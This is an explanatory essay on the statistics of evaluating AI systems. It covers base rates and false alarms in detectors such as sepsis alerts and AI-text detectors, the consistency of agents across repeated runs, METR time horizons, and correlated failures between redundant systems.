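Companies often use AI to detect rare events, such as a break-in to a computer network, an infection in a hospital patient or a request for help with a weapon. The detector can miss a real event or raise a false alarm, and a single accuracy figure combines the two errors. When real events are rare, that figure depends almost entirely on how the detector handles cases where there was nothing to find.

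### What an alarm means

Three measures keep the errors apart:

Sensitivity = share of real cases in which the detector raises an alarm

Specificity = share of all other cases in which it raises no alarm

Positive predictive value = share of alarms that are real

Testers can measure the first two on cases whose answers they know. The third also depends on the base rate, b, which is how common real cases are among all cases. A randomly chosen case is real and sets off an alarm with probability b × sensitivity. It is not real but sets off an alarm anyway with probability (1 − b) × (1 − specificity). Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives Bayes' rule for alarms:

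Predictive value = b × sensitivity ÷ (b × sensitivity + (1 − b) × (1 − specificity))

Suppose a detector has 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and one case in 10,000 is real. Among a million cases, 100 are real and the detector catches 99 of them. It also raises an alarm in 1% of the other 999,900, so only 99 of its 10,098 alarms are real. A detector that never raises an alarm makes 100 errors in the same million cases, so it is 99.99% accurate.

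| Base rate | Real alarms per million cases | False alarms per million cases | Predictive value | Accuracy of never raising an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 9% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 99,000 | 9,000 | 92% | 90% |

The detector is the same in every row. At a base rate of one in ten, 11 of every 12 alarms are real, and someone could reasonably act on each one. Even in the top row, an alarm raises the chance of a real case about a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1%. The absence of an alarm there is very reassuring, because only about one in 990,000 cases without an alarm is real.

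### Intrusions in a computer log

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) is an early account of this problem in computer security. Axelsson imagined a small site whose computers write a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, would give a base rate of 1 in 50,000. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, a detector that caught every intrusion could raise false alarms on only 1 in 100,000 harmless records. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, about 98% of its alarms would be false. Sensitivity matters much less, since at the lower false alarm rate, raising it from 70% to 100% increases the share of alarms that are real only from 58% to about 67%.

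Axelsson compared this target with published test results. Several detectors had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, so that between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 of their alarms would have been real. A few others came close to the target, but it was unclear whether they would do as well outside the tests. Axelsson assumed the intrusion rate, and nobody had measured how many false alarms security staff would tolerate. Studies of power station and factory operators suggested that most stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false.

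One response is not to act on every alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for this purpose. Waiting can help because a second alarm adds evidence. If two alarms about the same user were independent, the 99% detector's predictive value at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 would rise from 1% to about 50%. But an honest user with one odd habit may set off both alarms, in which case the second adds little evidence.

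### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, sells a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes an independent test, published in 2021, on nearly 40,000 hospitalisations, about 7% of which involved sepsis. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and 12% of those patients had sepsis. It missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. It classified about 80% of hospitalisations correctly, while a model that never raised an alert would have classified 93% correctly.

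Epic had reported much better results on a measure called the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 50%. Epic reported 76% to 83%, but the Michigan researchers found 63%. They attributed the difference to Epic's definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes and dated onset from when a clinician intervened. AUC does not depend directly on the base rate, so even a high AUC is a poor guide to how many alerts will be false.

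Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own patients. For each system, the researchers chose the alert threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

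| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Specificity | Predictive value | Predictive value ÷ base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 83% | 13% | 3 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 88% | 26% | 4 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 94% | 25% | 7 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 96% | 20% | 11 |

The new version was clearly better than the old one, whose predictive value at the same sensitivity was only 7% to 14%. Random alerts would have a predictive value equal to the base rate, so the last column shows how much more likely sepsis is after an alert. By that measure the model is most informative at MetroHealth, although a larger share of Oregon's alerts are real. If sepsis were as common at MetroHealth as in Oregon, about half of MetroHealth's alerts would be real.

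The 60% sensitivity excludes patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the model's scores for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model caught at most about 42% of all cases there. Epic said 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version in August 2025, and more than 100 still used the old one.

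The predictive value also depends on what counts as a case. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) covers 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine in Boston, where the new version ran without showing its alerts to staff. When the researchers counted each hospitalisation once, 14.5% of the alerts were real. But the model updates its score every 15 minutes, and a nurse has to make decisions based on the patient's current condition. When the researchers counted each prediction separately and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the predictive value fell to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every real one.

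The sepsis alert results by age show why it isn't safe to change the base rate in Bayes' rule and keep the same sensitivity and specificity. Sepsis was ten times as common in patients over 69 as in those under 34 (7.0% against 0.7%), yet alerts were less likely to be correct in the older group (14% against 23%). Specificity was 99.2% in the younger group but only 67.8% in the older one, probably because many older patients are ill in ways that resemble sepsis. Someone who applied the overall sensitivity and specificity to the younger group would have expected about 3% of alerts to be correct, rather than 23%.

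### Text written by AI

A change in the base rate can also make a detector useful. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran the essays from 7,462 applications to an American master's programme through GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text. Three of the six yearly rounds came before applicants could realistically have used ChatGPT, which appeared one day before the 2022 deadline. In those rounds GPTZero flagged between 0.5% and 1.4% of applicants, and the researchers treat all these flags as false. In 2025 it flagged 56% of applicants.

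If GPTZero still wrongly flagged no more than 1.4% of applicants in 2025, the predictive value of the same software (the share of its flags that were right) had risen from zero to at least 97%. Nobody can check that error rate directly, because no set of essays from 2025 is known to be human-written. At a programme where only 1% of applicants used AI, just over half of the flags would be right, even if GPTZero caught every one of those applicants and had its average false positive rate (1 − specificity) of 0.8%.

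The false positive rate also varies with the threshold, the detector and the text. GPTZero can label an essay "mixed" when it finds both human and AI writing, and Isley and colleagues found that counting these labels as positives, at any level of confidence, raised the rate to between 4.7% and 6.8% of applicants. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested other detectors on pre-ChatGPT academic writing by non-native English speakers and found false positive rates from 0.2% to 100%. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), thresholds that gave a 1% rate on benchmark text gave higher rates on real web pages. The errors clustered on particular sites, apparently because the detectors reacted to page templates.

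Researchers disagree about how often even the best detectors produce false positives. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5% without losing accuracy, while *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) reports high rates for Pangram under some definitions of AI-generated text. The false positive rate matters most when few texts are AI-written. If 1% of texts are AI-written and a detector catches them all, 67% of the texts it flags are AI-written at a false positive rate of 0.5%, but only 17% are at a rate of 5%.

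A detector may also report that an essay is "98% AI-generated". *Who Wrote This?* (2026) explains that readers can't take this score as the probability that AI wrote the essay unless they know the base rate the detector's designers assumed when calibrating it.

### Test sets with too many real cases

To measure sensitivity, evaluators usually test a detector on a much higher proportion of real cases than it will meet in use, so its predictive value in the test is a poor guide to its predictive value in use. *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (2026) tested a content moderation system on 934 risky items and 566 harmless ones. The version with the best balance of sensitivity and specificity caught 98.8% of the risky items and wrongly flagged 7.1% of the harmless ones, so about 96% of its flags were right. With the same error rates, only about 1.4% of its flags would be right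 if one item in 1,000 were risky.

Rare events are also hard to count. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A detector with 99% sensitivity and specificity would flag about 1.05% of messages, 21 times the true share. An analyst could subtract the expected false alarms, but if specificity were actually 98.95%, the corrected estimate would still be twice the true share. OpenAI also warns that small differences in measurement can significantly change the numbers it reports.

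### What a simple rule would score

"Base rate" can also mean the score that a simple rule, or an ordinary person, would get on the same cases. Suppose 94% of a company's customer emails ask where an order is, and a keyword search can answer all of them. An AI system that handles 95% of the emails, including all the order questions, handles only one in six of the others.

A corrected score makes this visible. If a is the system's accuracy and e is the accuracy of the simple rule:

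Corrected score = (a − e) ÷ (1 − e)

Accuracy can be scored against a baseline, such as a simple rule or guessing, by dividing the system's gain over the baseline by the largest gain possible. The score is 0 for a system that only matches the baseline and 1 for a perfect one. An email system with 95% accuracy scores 0.17 (0.01 ÷ 0.06) if a simple rule gets 94%. On a four-option multiple-choice test, where guessing gives 25%, the same accuracy scores 0.93.

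The choice of comparison can change the result completely. Cohen's kappa, a common version of this score, sets e to the agreement expected if the detector raised the same number of alarms at random. Another version, sensitivity + specificity − 1, gives real cases and other cases equal weight. For the detector with 99% sensitivity and specificity, the results are:

| Comparison | Score at 1 in 10,000 | Score at 1 in 10 |
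|---|---|---|
| Never raising an alarm | −99 | 0.90 |
| Same number of alarms at random (Cohen's kappa) | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Sensitivity + specificity − 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The score of −99 means the detector makes 100 times as many errors as one that never raises an alarm. Only the first detector finds any cases, though, so the comparison is useful only if a missed case is no worse than a false alarm. The last row helps compare detectors tested at different base rates, but it doesn't show how many false alarms staff will face.

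Agreement between human judges needs the same correction. OpenAI had clinicians rate its model's answers to people in distress, and they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, which the company called "fair". If two clinicians each reject half the answers, they will agree on 50% by chance, so 74% agreement gives a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.48. If each rejects a fifth, they will agree on 68% by chance, and the same 74% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.19.

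An AI system is often best compared with the people who already do the job, just as a driverless car's crash rate should be compared with that of human drivers. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis in the 2021 study, the model flagged only 183 who had not received timely antibiotics anyway. The second version gave staff more notice. Wong and colleagues found that, in the cases it caught, its alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first showed signs of suspecting sepsis, depending on the health system.

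Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge whether 100 essays were AI-written, half of which GPTZero had flagged. The officers' AUC was 0.70, well above guessing but far below what commercial detectors achieve. The study scored the officers against GPTZero's labels, so the AUC measures how far they agreed with the detector, and any mistakes in those labels would count against them.

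### When false alarms are worth checking

A low predictive value can be acceptable if alarms are cheap to check and missed cases are costly. Suppose each check costs k and finding a real case prevents a loss of v. Checking pays for itself on average if:

Predictive value > k ÷ v

If checking an alarm costs $20 and catching a real case prevents a $5,000 loss, checking breaks even when 0.4% of alarms are real. The detector with a predictive value of about 1% is therefore worth using, with about $2,040 spent on checks for each case found. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it would remain worthwhile until real cases became rarer than about 1 in 25,000. The $5,000 should include only losses that nobody would have prevented without the alarm.

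Automated review can be very cheap. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) examined a rule that sends a language model's response for review whenever the user's request shows any sign of harm. Only 12.8% of the reviewed responses were harmful, but the rule caught 77.3% of all harmful responses. At 10 cents a review, finding each harmful response would cost about 78 cents. The rule missed 32 harmful responses because the requests had seemed harmless, and 29 of those responses were at the lowest level of severity.

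Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. If checking each alert took five minutes, nurses and doctors would spend about two to three hours finding one case. That seems reasonable if it leads to earlier treatment of a condition that often kills, but the study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

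The break-even rule also holds only if staff check the last alert as carefully as the first. If they start ignoring alerts, the model's effective sensitivity falls. Hospitals often mute further alerts for a few hours after each one, and Wong and colleagues recommend this to reduce the burden. But in the Boston data, Tuttle and colleagues found that muting alerts for eight hours reduced the model's AUC from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. They suggest that early false alerts had silenced later ones that would have come when the patient was about to develop sepsis.

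The acceptable number of false positives also depends on the response to an alarm. Showing a crisis helpline number to a ChatGPT user who doesn't need it does little harm, so OpenAI can tolerate some false positives to catch more people at risk. Sending the police to the user's home would require much stronger evidence.

Rejecting an applicant for using AI is a similar case, because there is no easy way to check who wrote an essay. The harm, h, then falls only on people who are wrongly flagged, and acting on a flag is justified if the predictive value exceeds h ÷ (h + v), where v is now the benefit of acting on a correct flag. If rejecting an honest applicant is 20 times as bad as admitting one who broke the rule, the threshold is about 95%. The predictive value of GPTZero's flags in 2025 would probably meet this threshold, but it would fall far short at a programme where 1% of applicants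 used AI.

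## Repeated runs and long tasks

An AI agent can complete a task on one attempt and fail at it on the next, so two very different agents can have the same success rate. Suppose a test has 100 tasks. A steady agent always solves the same 80 and never the other 20. An erratic agent has an 80% chance of solving any of the 100 on each attempt. An evaluator who runs every task once would score both at about 80%.

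Running every task five times shows the difference between the two agents. The steady agent succeeds in all five runs on 80% of the tasks. The erratic agent does so on only 33% (0.8⁵), although it succeeds at least once on almost every task.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Evaluators use two measures for repeated runs. If p is an agent's chance of success on a task, k is the number of runs, and the runs are independent:

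pass@k (at least one success in k runs) = average over tasks of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k (success in all k runs) = average over tasks of pᵏ

| Runs per task | Steady agent, both measures | Erratic agent, pass@k | Erratic agent, pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 80% | 99.2% | 51% |
| 5 | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |
| 10 | 80% | Almost 100% | 11% |

These two agents are the extremes. Any agent that averages 80% has a pass^5 somewhere between 33% and 80%, and the average alone doesn't show where.

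Pass@k suits work where someone can easily recognise a correct result and discard the rest, such as programming with a good set of tests. The erratic agent would then need an average of 1.25 attempts per task, while the steady agent would gain nothing from trying again. If the tests are weak, pass@k overstates performance, because the programmer may accept a wrong result.

Pass^k suits work in which every attempt takes effect. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline's agent that approves a refund request in three of five attempts and denies it in the other two. An agent that consistently passes or fails each task is easier to manage, because once the airline knows which tasks the agent always fails, it can send them to human staff.

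### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, an agent talks to simulated airline customers and changes their bookings. The researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

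They divided reliability into four dimensions, with twelve measures in total:

| Dimension | What the researchers did | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times | Whether results, actions and costs stayed the same |
| Robustness | Reworded each task five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed data formats and tool names | Accuracy as a share of normal accuracy |
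| Predictability | Asked the agent how confident it was after each task | How well its confidence matched its success |
| Safety | Had a language model check each run for broken rules | How often the agent broke rules, and how badly |

Accuracy rose substantially over 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly. It rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, and the amount of computing they used varied widely. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but some still failed when a request was reworded without changing its meaning. The newest models broke fewer rules, and the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

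In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. The team had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8, so the trend stops at mid-2026. The tracker also measures how consistent an agent's results are, which a single success rate does not show. Two agents on its leaderboard have almost the same accuracy, 50.3% and 49.9%, but score 0.55 and 0.67 for consistency.

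The formula for this score, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed, is:

Outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the rest, and 0.04 if the split is three to two. The steady agent would score 1 and the erratic agent about 0.49. The most accurate agent on the tracker, at 80.0%, scores 0.85, closer to the steady agent's score. The draft's formula mistakenly gave zero to every task with mixed results until four outside readers pointed out the error. With only five runs, an agent that succeeded or failed at random, with equal probability, would still average 0.2, because some of its tasks would come out the same way every time by luck.

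### Criticisms of the reliability scores

A reviewer of the draft on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, objected that the overall score weights its components equally, although a bank and a research assistant need different things. This matters on the tracker, where the top agent leads the runner-up by 0.87 to 0.86 entirely because of predictability. The runner-up is slightly ahead on both consistency and robustness, so it is probably the better choice for a company that never looks at confidence ratings. The reviewer also warned that related measures may count the same quality twice, that a model's rating of its own confidence is a weak signal, and that the language model judging harm may be unreliable.

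The rise in reliability is also hard to compare with the rise in accuracy, because reliability starts from a high floor. Accuracy on the tracker ranges from 17% to 80%, and reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Even the least accurate agent scores 0.92 for robustness and 0.80 for outcome consistency, because an agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent. Between the worst and best scores, errors fall by about three-quarters and reliability's shortfall from a perfect 1 falls by more than half, a much smaller difference than the raw ranges suggest. The four most accurate agents are also the four most reliable.

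In *New Paper*, a blog post about the draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy without improving slowly. If their trend continued linearly, agents would reach 100% reliability in three years. They don't expect this because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They also consider whether high accuracy could make unpredictable failures tolerable, and argue that agents working alone in high-stakes settings would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy.

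The study used one software setup for each benchmark and, where possible, turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' answers. Agents are ordinarily used with that randomness on, so they may be less consistent than these scores imply. A company choosing an agent would learn more from the individual measures than from the total, and most from running its own tasks several times.

### Chains of steps

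A long task gives an agent many chances to fail. If all n steps of a task must succeed, and the agent completes each one independently with probability p, its chance of completing the task is pⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that is 99% reliable per step is more likely to fail than succeed once a task exceeds 68 steps. Small improvements are therefore valuable, and going from 99% to 99.9% per step raises the chance of completing a 100-step task from 37% to 90%.

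The rule is too pessimistic for an agent that notices and corrects its mistakes. If an agent makes an error in 1% of steps but corrects 90% of those errors in time, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and it completes 90% of 100-step tasks. The Princeton results suggest that agents do recover from some problems. Every agent on Princeton's tracker kept at least 81% of its normal accuracy when the researchers injected faults. By comparison, an agent would complete only 11% of tasks that needed ten tool calls if a fifth of the calls failed and each failure ended the task. But agents may recover much less often from mistakes in their own reasoning, which don't produce an error message as a broken tool usually does.

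Steps also don't fail independently. Suppose an agent makes no errors in half of its tasks and errs in 2% of steps in the other half. Its average error rate is 1% per step, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks, compared with 37% if every step had an independent 1% chance of error. It completes more because its errors cluster in tasks it would probably have failed anyway.

Dependence can also make long tasks harder than the rule predicts. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested this with chains of arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next calculation. The 24-step version of each problem was the first half of the 48-step version, so the first 24 steps should have been equally easy in both. The model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 short runs, but in only 573 of 800 long runs.

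Zhao found the same effect in three further experiments. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, doubling the length from 48 to 96 steps reduced success on the first 48 by 31.5 percentage points. The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, even though they added only 144 tokens (the word fragments that models process) for Qwen. When Zhao gave Qwen the second half of a problem as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate result, its error rate fell back to roughly that of a short task. Splitting up long tasks may therefore help developers, provided something can check the results passed from one part to the next. These were small models doing arithmetic, and the effect could be larger or smaller for agents that use tools.

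### METR's time horizons

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures task length by how long people take. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the time people take to complete tasks that an agent has a 50% chance of completing. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% time horizon of about 110 minutes.

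As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays experienced professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ˢ)

Here t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon, and s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work unattended. When agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people. The people METR hires are new to each task, so an employee who already knows the project might take much less time.

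A 50% horizon doesn't show whether an agent gets mixed results on each task or consistently succeeds on some and fails on others. GPT-5's horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so retrying would help with only some of the failures.

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks of that length. The full title of its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports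 that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Progress was weaker on tasks that require judgement. METR's staff found none of the evaluations models designed for them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The trend is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the calculation included people's failed attempts. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

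Equal multiples of a time horizon may not represent equal progress either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

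### The half-life model

Many users need more than a 50% chance of success. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate how long a task an agent can complete at higher success rates. The model assumes a constant hazard, meaning that the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human task time, however far it has already got. This is the rule for independent steps with minutes in place of steps:

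Chance of success = 0.5^(t ÷ h)

The 50% horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks. Under the model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one-seventieth of it.

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum post, reports that METR measured GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes. That is less than a fifth of its 50% horizon, whereas Ord's model predicts 44 minutes. Fitting METR's type of curve to the two measured horizons gives another set of estimates:

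| Success rate | GPT-5's horizon with a constant hazard | GPT-5's horizon on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 21 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 2 minutes | 29 seconds |
| 99.9% | 12 seconds | 2 seconds |

The lower rows are extrapolations and mainly show how much the estimates depend on the choice of curve. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If 1% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent could not score above 99%.

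The model also gives a rough estimate of when high reliability might arrive. A factor of 69 is about six doublings. If horizons double every seven months, as Ord assumed, an agent's 99% horizon would reach a given length about three and a half years after its 50% horizon did. At the four-month doubling time that Newsroom America reports, the delay would be about two years. If the 99% horizon is shorter than a constant hazard implies, as GPT-5's results suggest, the delay would be longer.

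### Whether the hazard is constant

Ord's model fitted METR's early data well, but most later evidence is against a constant hazard for each agent. On the fitted curves that Zhao reports for METR's newer data, nine of the ten leading models have an 80% horizon that is at most a quarter of their 50% horizon. OpenAI's success rates for its research agents fall from 46% to 35% when tasks take twice as long, whereas a constant hazard would predict a fall to about 21%. Ord concluded in 2026 that the hazard probably falls as a task goes on.

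Zhao shows that these curves cannot establish that conclusion, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half. Its overall success rate is 72% on one-hour tasks, 25% on ten-hour tasks and 23% on eleven-hour tasks. The first hour of length reduces the success rate by 28%, while the eleventh reduces the remaining success rate by only 7%. The hazard is constant within every task, but it appears to fall because almost all the long tasks that the agent completes are from the easier half.

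Repeated runs provide a better test. If an agent fails at a constant rate z per hour on some task, its chance of completing t hours of work in each of four runs is (e⁻ᶻᵗ)⁴, the same as its chance of completing a single task four times as long. This holds for both easy and hard tasks, so the single-run horizon should be four times the horizon for four successes in a row, as long as short and long tasks have the same mix of difficulty. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's runs that found a factor of only about 2.3 to 2.4. Under these assumptions, the chance of failure grows faster than in proportion to length, so the hazard rises rather than falls.

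Zhao's own estimates were in the same direction for nine of the ten leading models in the newer data. But when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed completing, the result was no longer clear for any of the ten. METR's estimates of human times for the other tasks may therefore explain part of the result.

Even a clear result would have two possible explanations. Agents might become more likely to fail as they work, perhaps because earlier mistakes accumulate, or longer tasks might be harder from the start, as in Zhao's arithmetic problems, where a longer prompt made the same early steps less reliable. Data on whether an agent finished a task generally can't distinguish the two. Zhao recommends that evaluators also record whether each run is still correct at fixed checkpoints, using tasks whose early stages are comparable. Checking and correcting the work partway through should help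 if mistakes accumulate, but if long tasks are harder from the start, developers would need to simplify what the agent receives at the beginning.

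## Failures that happen together

A company whose AI system fails on 1% of cases can add a second system to catch the mistakes. If the second also fails on 1% of cases, and the two fail independently, both fail on 0.01% of cases (0.01 × 0.01), so the pair handles 99.99%. If they always fail on the same cases, the second system adds nothing, even though each system still has 99% coverage. Separate systems can fail together, as the steps of one task can, and so can copies of one system.

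### Two systems with correlated errors

Let E₁ be 1 when the first system fails on a case and 0 when it succeeds, and define E₂ the same way for the second. The average of E₁ is the first system's failure rate, f₁, and its variance is f₁(1 − f₁). The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both systems fail, so the average of that product is the joint failure rate. For any two quantities, the average of the product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. The covariance is the correlation, ρ, times the two standard deviations, which gives:

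Joint failure rate = f₁f₂ + ρ√(f₁(1 − f₁)f₂(1 − f₂))

The first term is what the rate would be if the failures were independent. If each system fails 1% of the time and ρ is 0.3, the second term is 0.3 × 0.0099, or about 0.30%, and the total is 0.31%.

| Correlation between errors | Both fail, if each fails 1% of the time | Both fail, if each fails 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
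| 0.01 | 0.02% | 0.0011% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 0.010% |
| 0.3 | 0.31% | 0.030% |
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |

At a correlation of 0.3, the second system still prevents more than two-thirds of the first one's failures. But assuming independence would underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of 31 in the middle column and about 300 in the right-hand one, an error that grows as the individual systems improve.

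A second system can also be useless as a backup even when the correlation between the two systems' failures is well below 1. Suppose one system fails 1% of the time and the other 5%, and the weaker one fails whenever the better one does. The weaker system then catches none of the better one's failures, yet the correlation is only 0.44, because most of the weaker system's failures occur when the better system succeeds.

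### Common causes

Safety engineers encountered this problem in hardware long before anyone combined language models. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen credit the nuclear industry with much of the early work, beginning with a 1975 reactor safety study. In a common-cause failure, a single cause makes several systems fail together. For example, two cooling pumps may both stop because debris has blocked their shared inlet, or because a technician fitted the same wrong part to each.

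The usual way to allow for this is the beta-factor model. It splits each system's failures into a share β that comes from common causes and a remainder that is independent. For two identical systems:

Joint failure rate ≈ βf + ((1 − β)f)²

If each pump fails on 1% of demands and β is 10%, both fail on about 0.108% of demands. Common-cause failures make up nearly all of this, at 0.1% of demands. Adding a third identical pump would reduce the rate at which all the pumps fail only to about 0.100%, because whatever stops two pumps together also stops the third. Giving the two pumps separate inlets instead might halve β, which would reduce the rate to 0.059%.

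For identical systems that rarely fail, β has almost the same effect as the correlation ρ in the earlier formula. It is hard to estimate because joint failures are too rare for most companies to count. Engineers following the safety standard IEC 61508 therefore estimate β from their answers to a checklist about design and operating practice. The estimate relies on generic assumptions, so it is closer to informed judgement than to measurement. The model also assumes that a common cause always disables every system in the group. Alternatives such as the alpha-factor model estimate separately how often two, three or more systems fail together.

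### Twenty-seven programs for one job

In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program and the versions vote. Software engineers hoped that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson reported a test of this in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities, one in Virginia and one in California, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers then ran all of them on the same million random inputs.

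Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as we would expect if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the expected overlap would have been less than one input.

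Some of the shared faults came from gaps in the students' knowledge. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's rounding. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line.

Knight and Leveson cautiously concluded that voting may deliver less reliability than expected if failures were independent, not that it fails. They had tested one application, with programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience.

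Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why programmers who never communicate would still fail together. Some inputs are harder than others. Let d be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on a given input. Two programs chosen at random both fail on that input with probability d². Averaging over inputs gives:

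Joint failure rate = average of d² = (average of d)² + variance of d

The programs fail independently overall only if the variance is zero, meaning that every input is equally hard. Suppose no program fails on 98% of inputs, and half of all programs fail on each of the other 2%. The average failure rate is 1%, but two programs fail together on 0.5% of inputs (0.02 × 0.5²), which is 50 times the 0.01% expected if they failed independently overall. This happens even though the programmers copied nothing from each other and the two programs fail independently on any single input.

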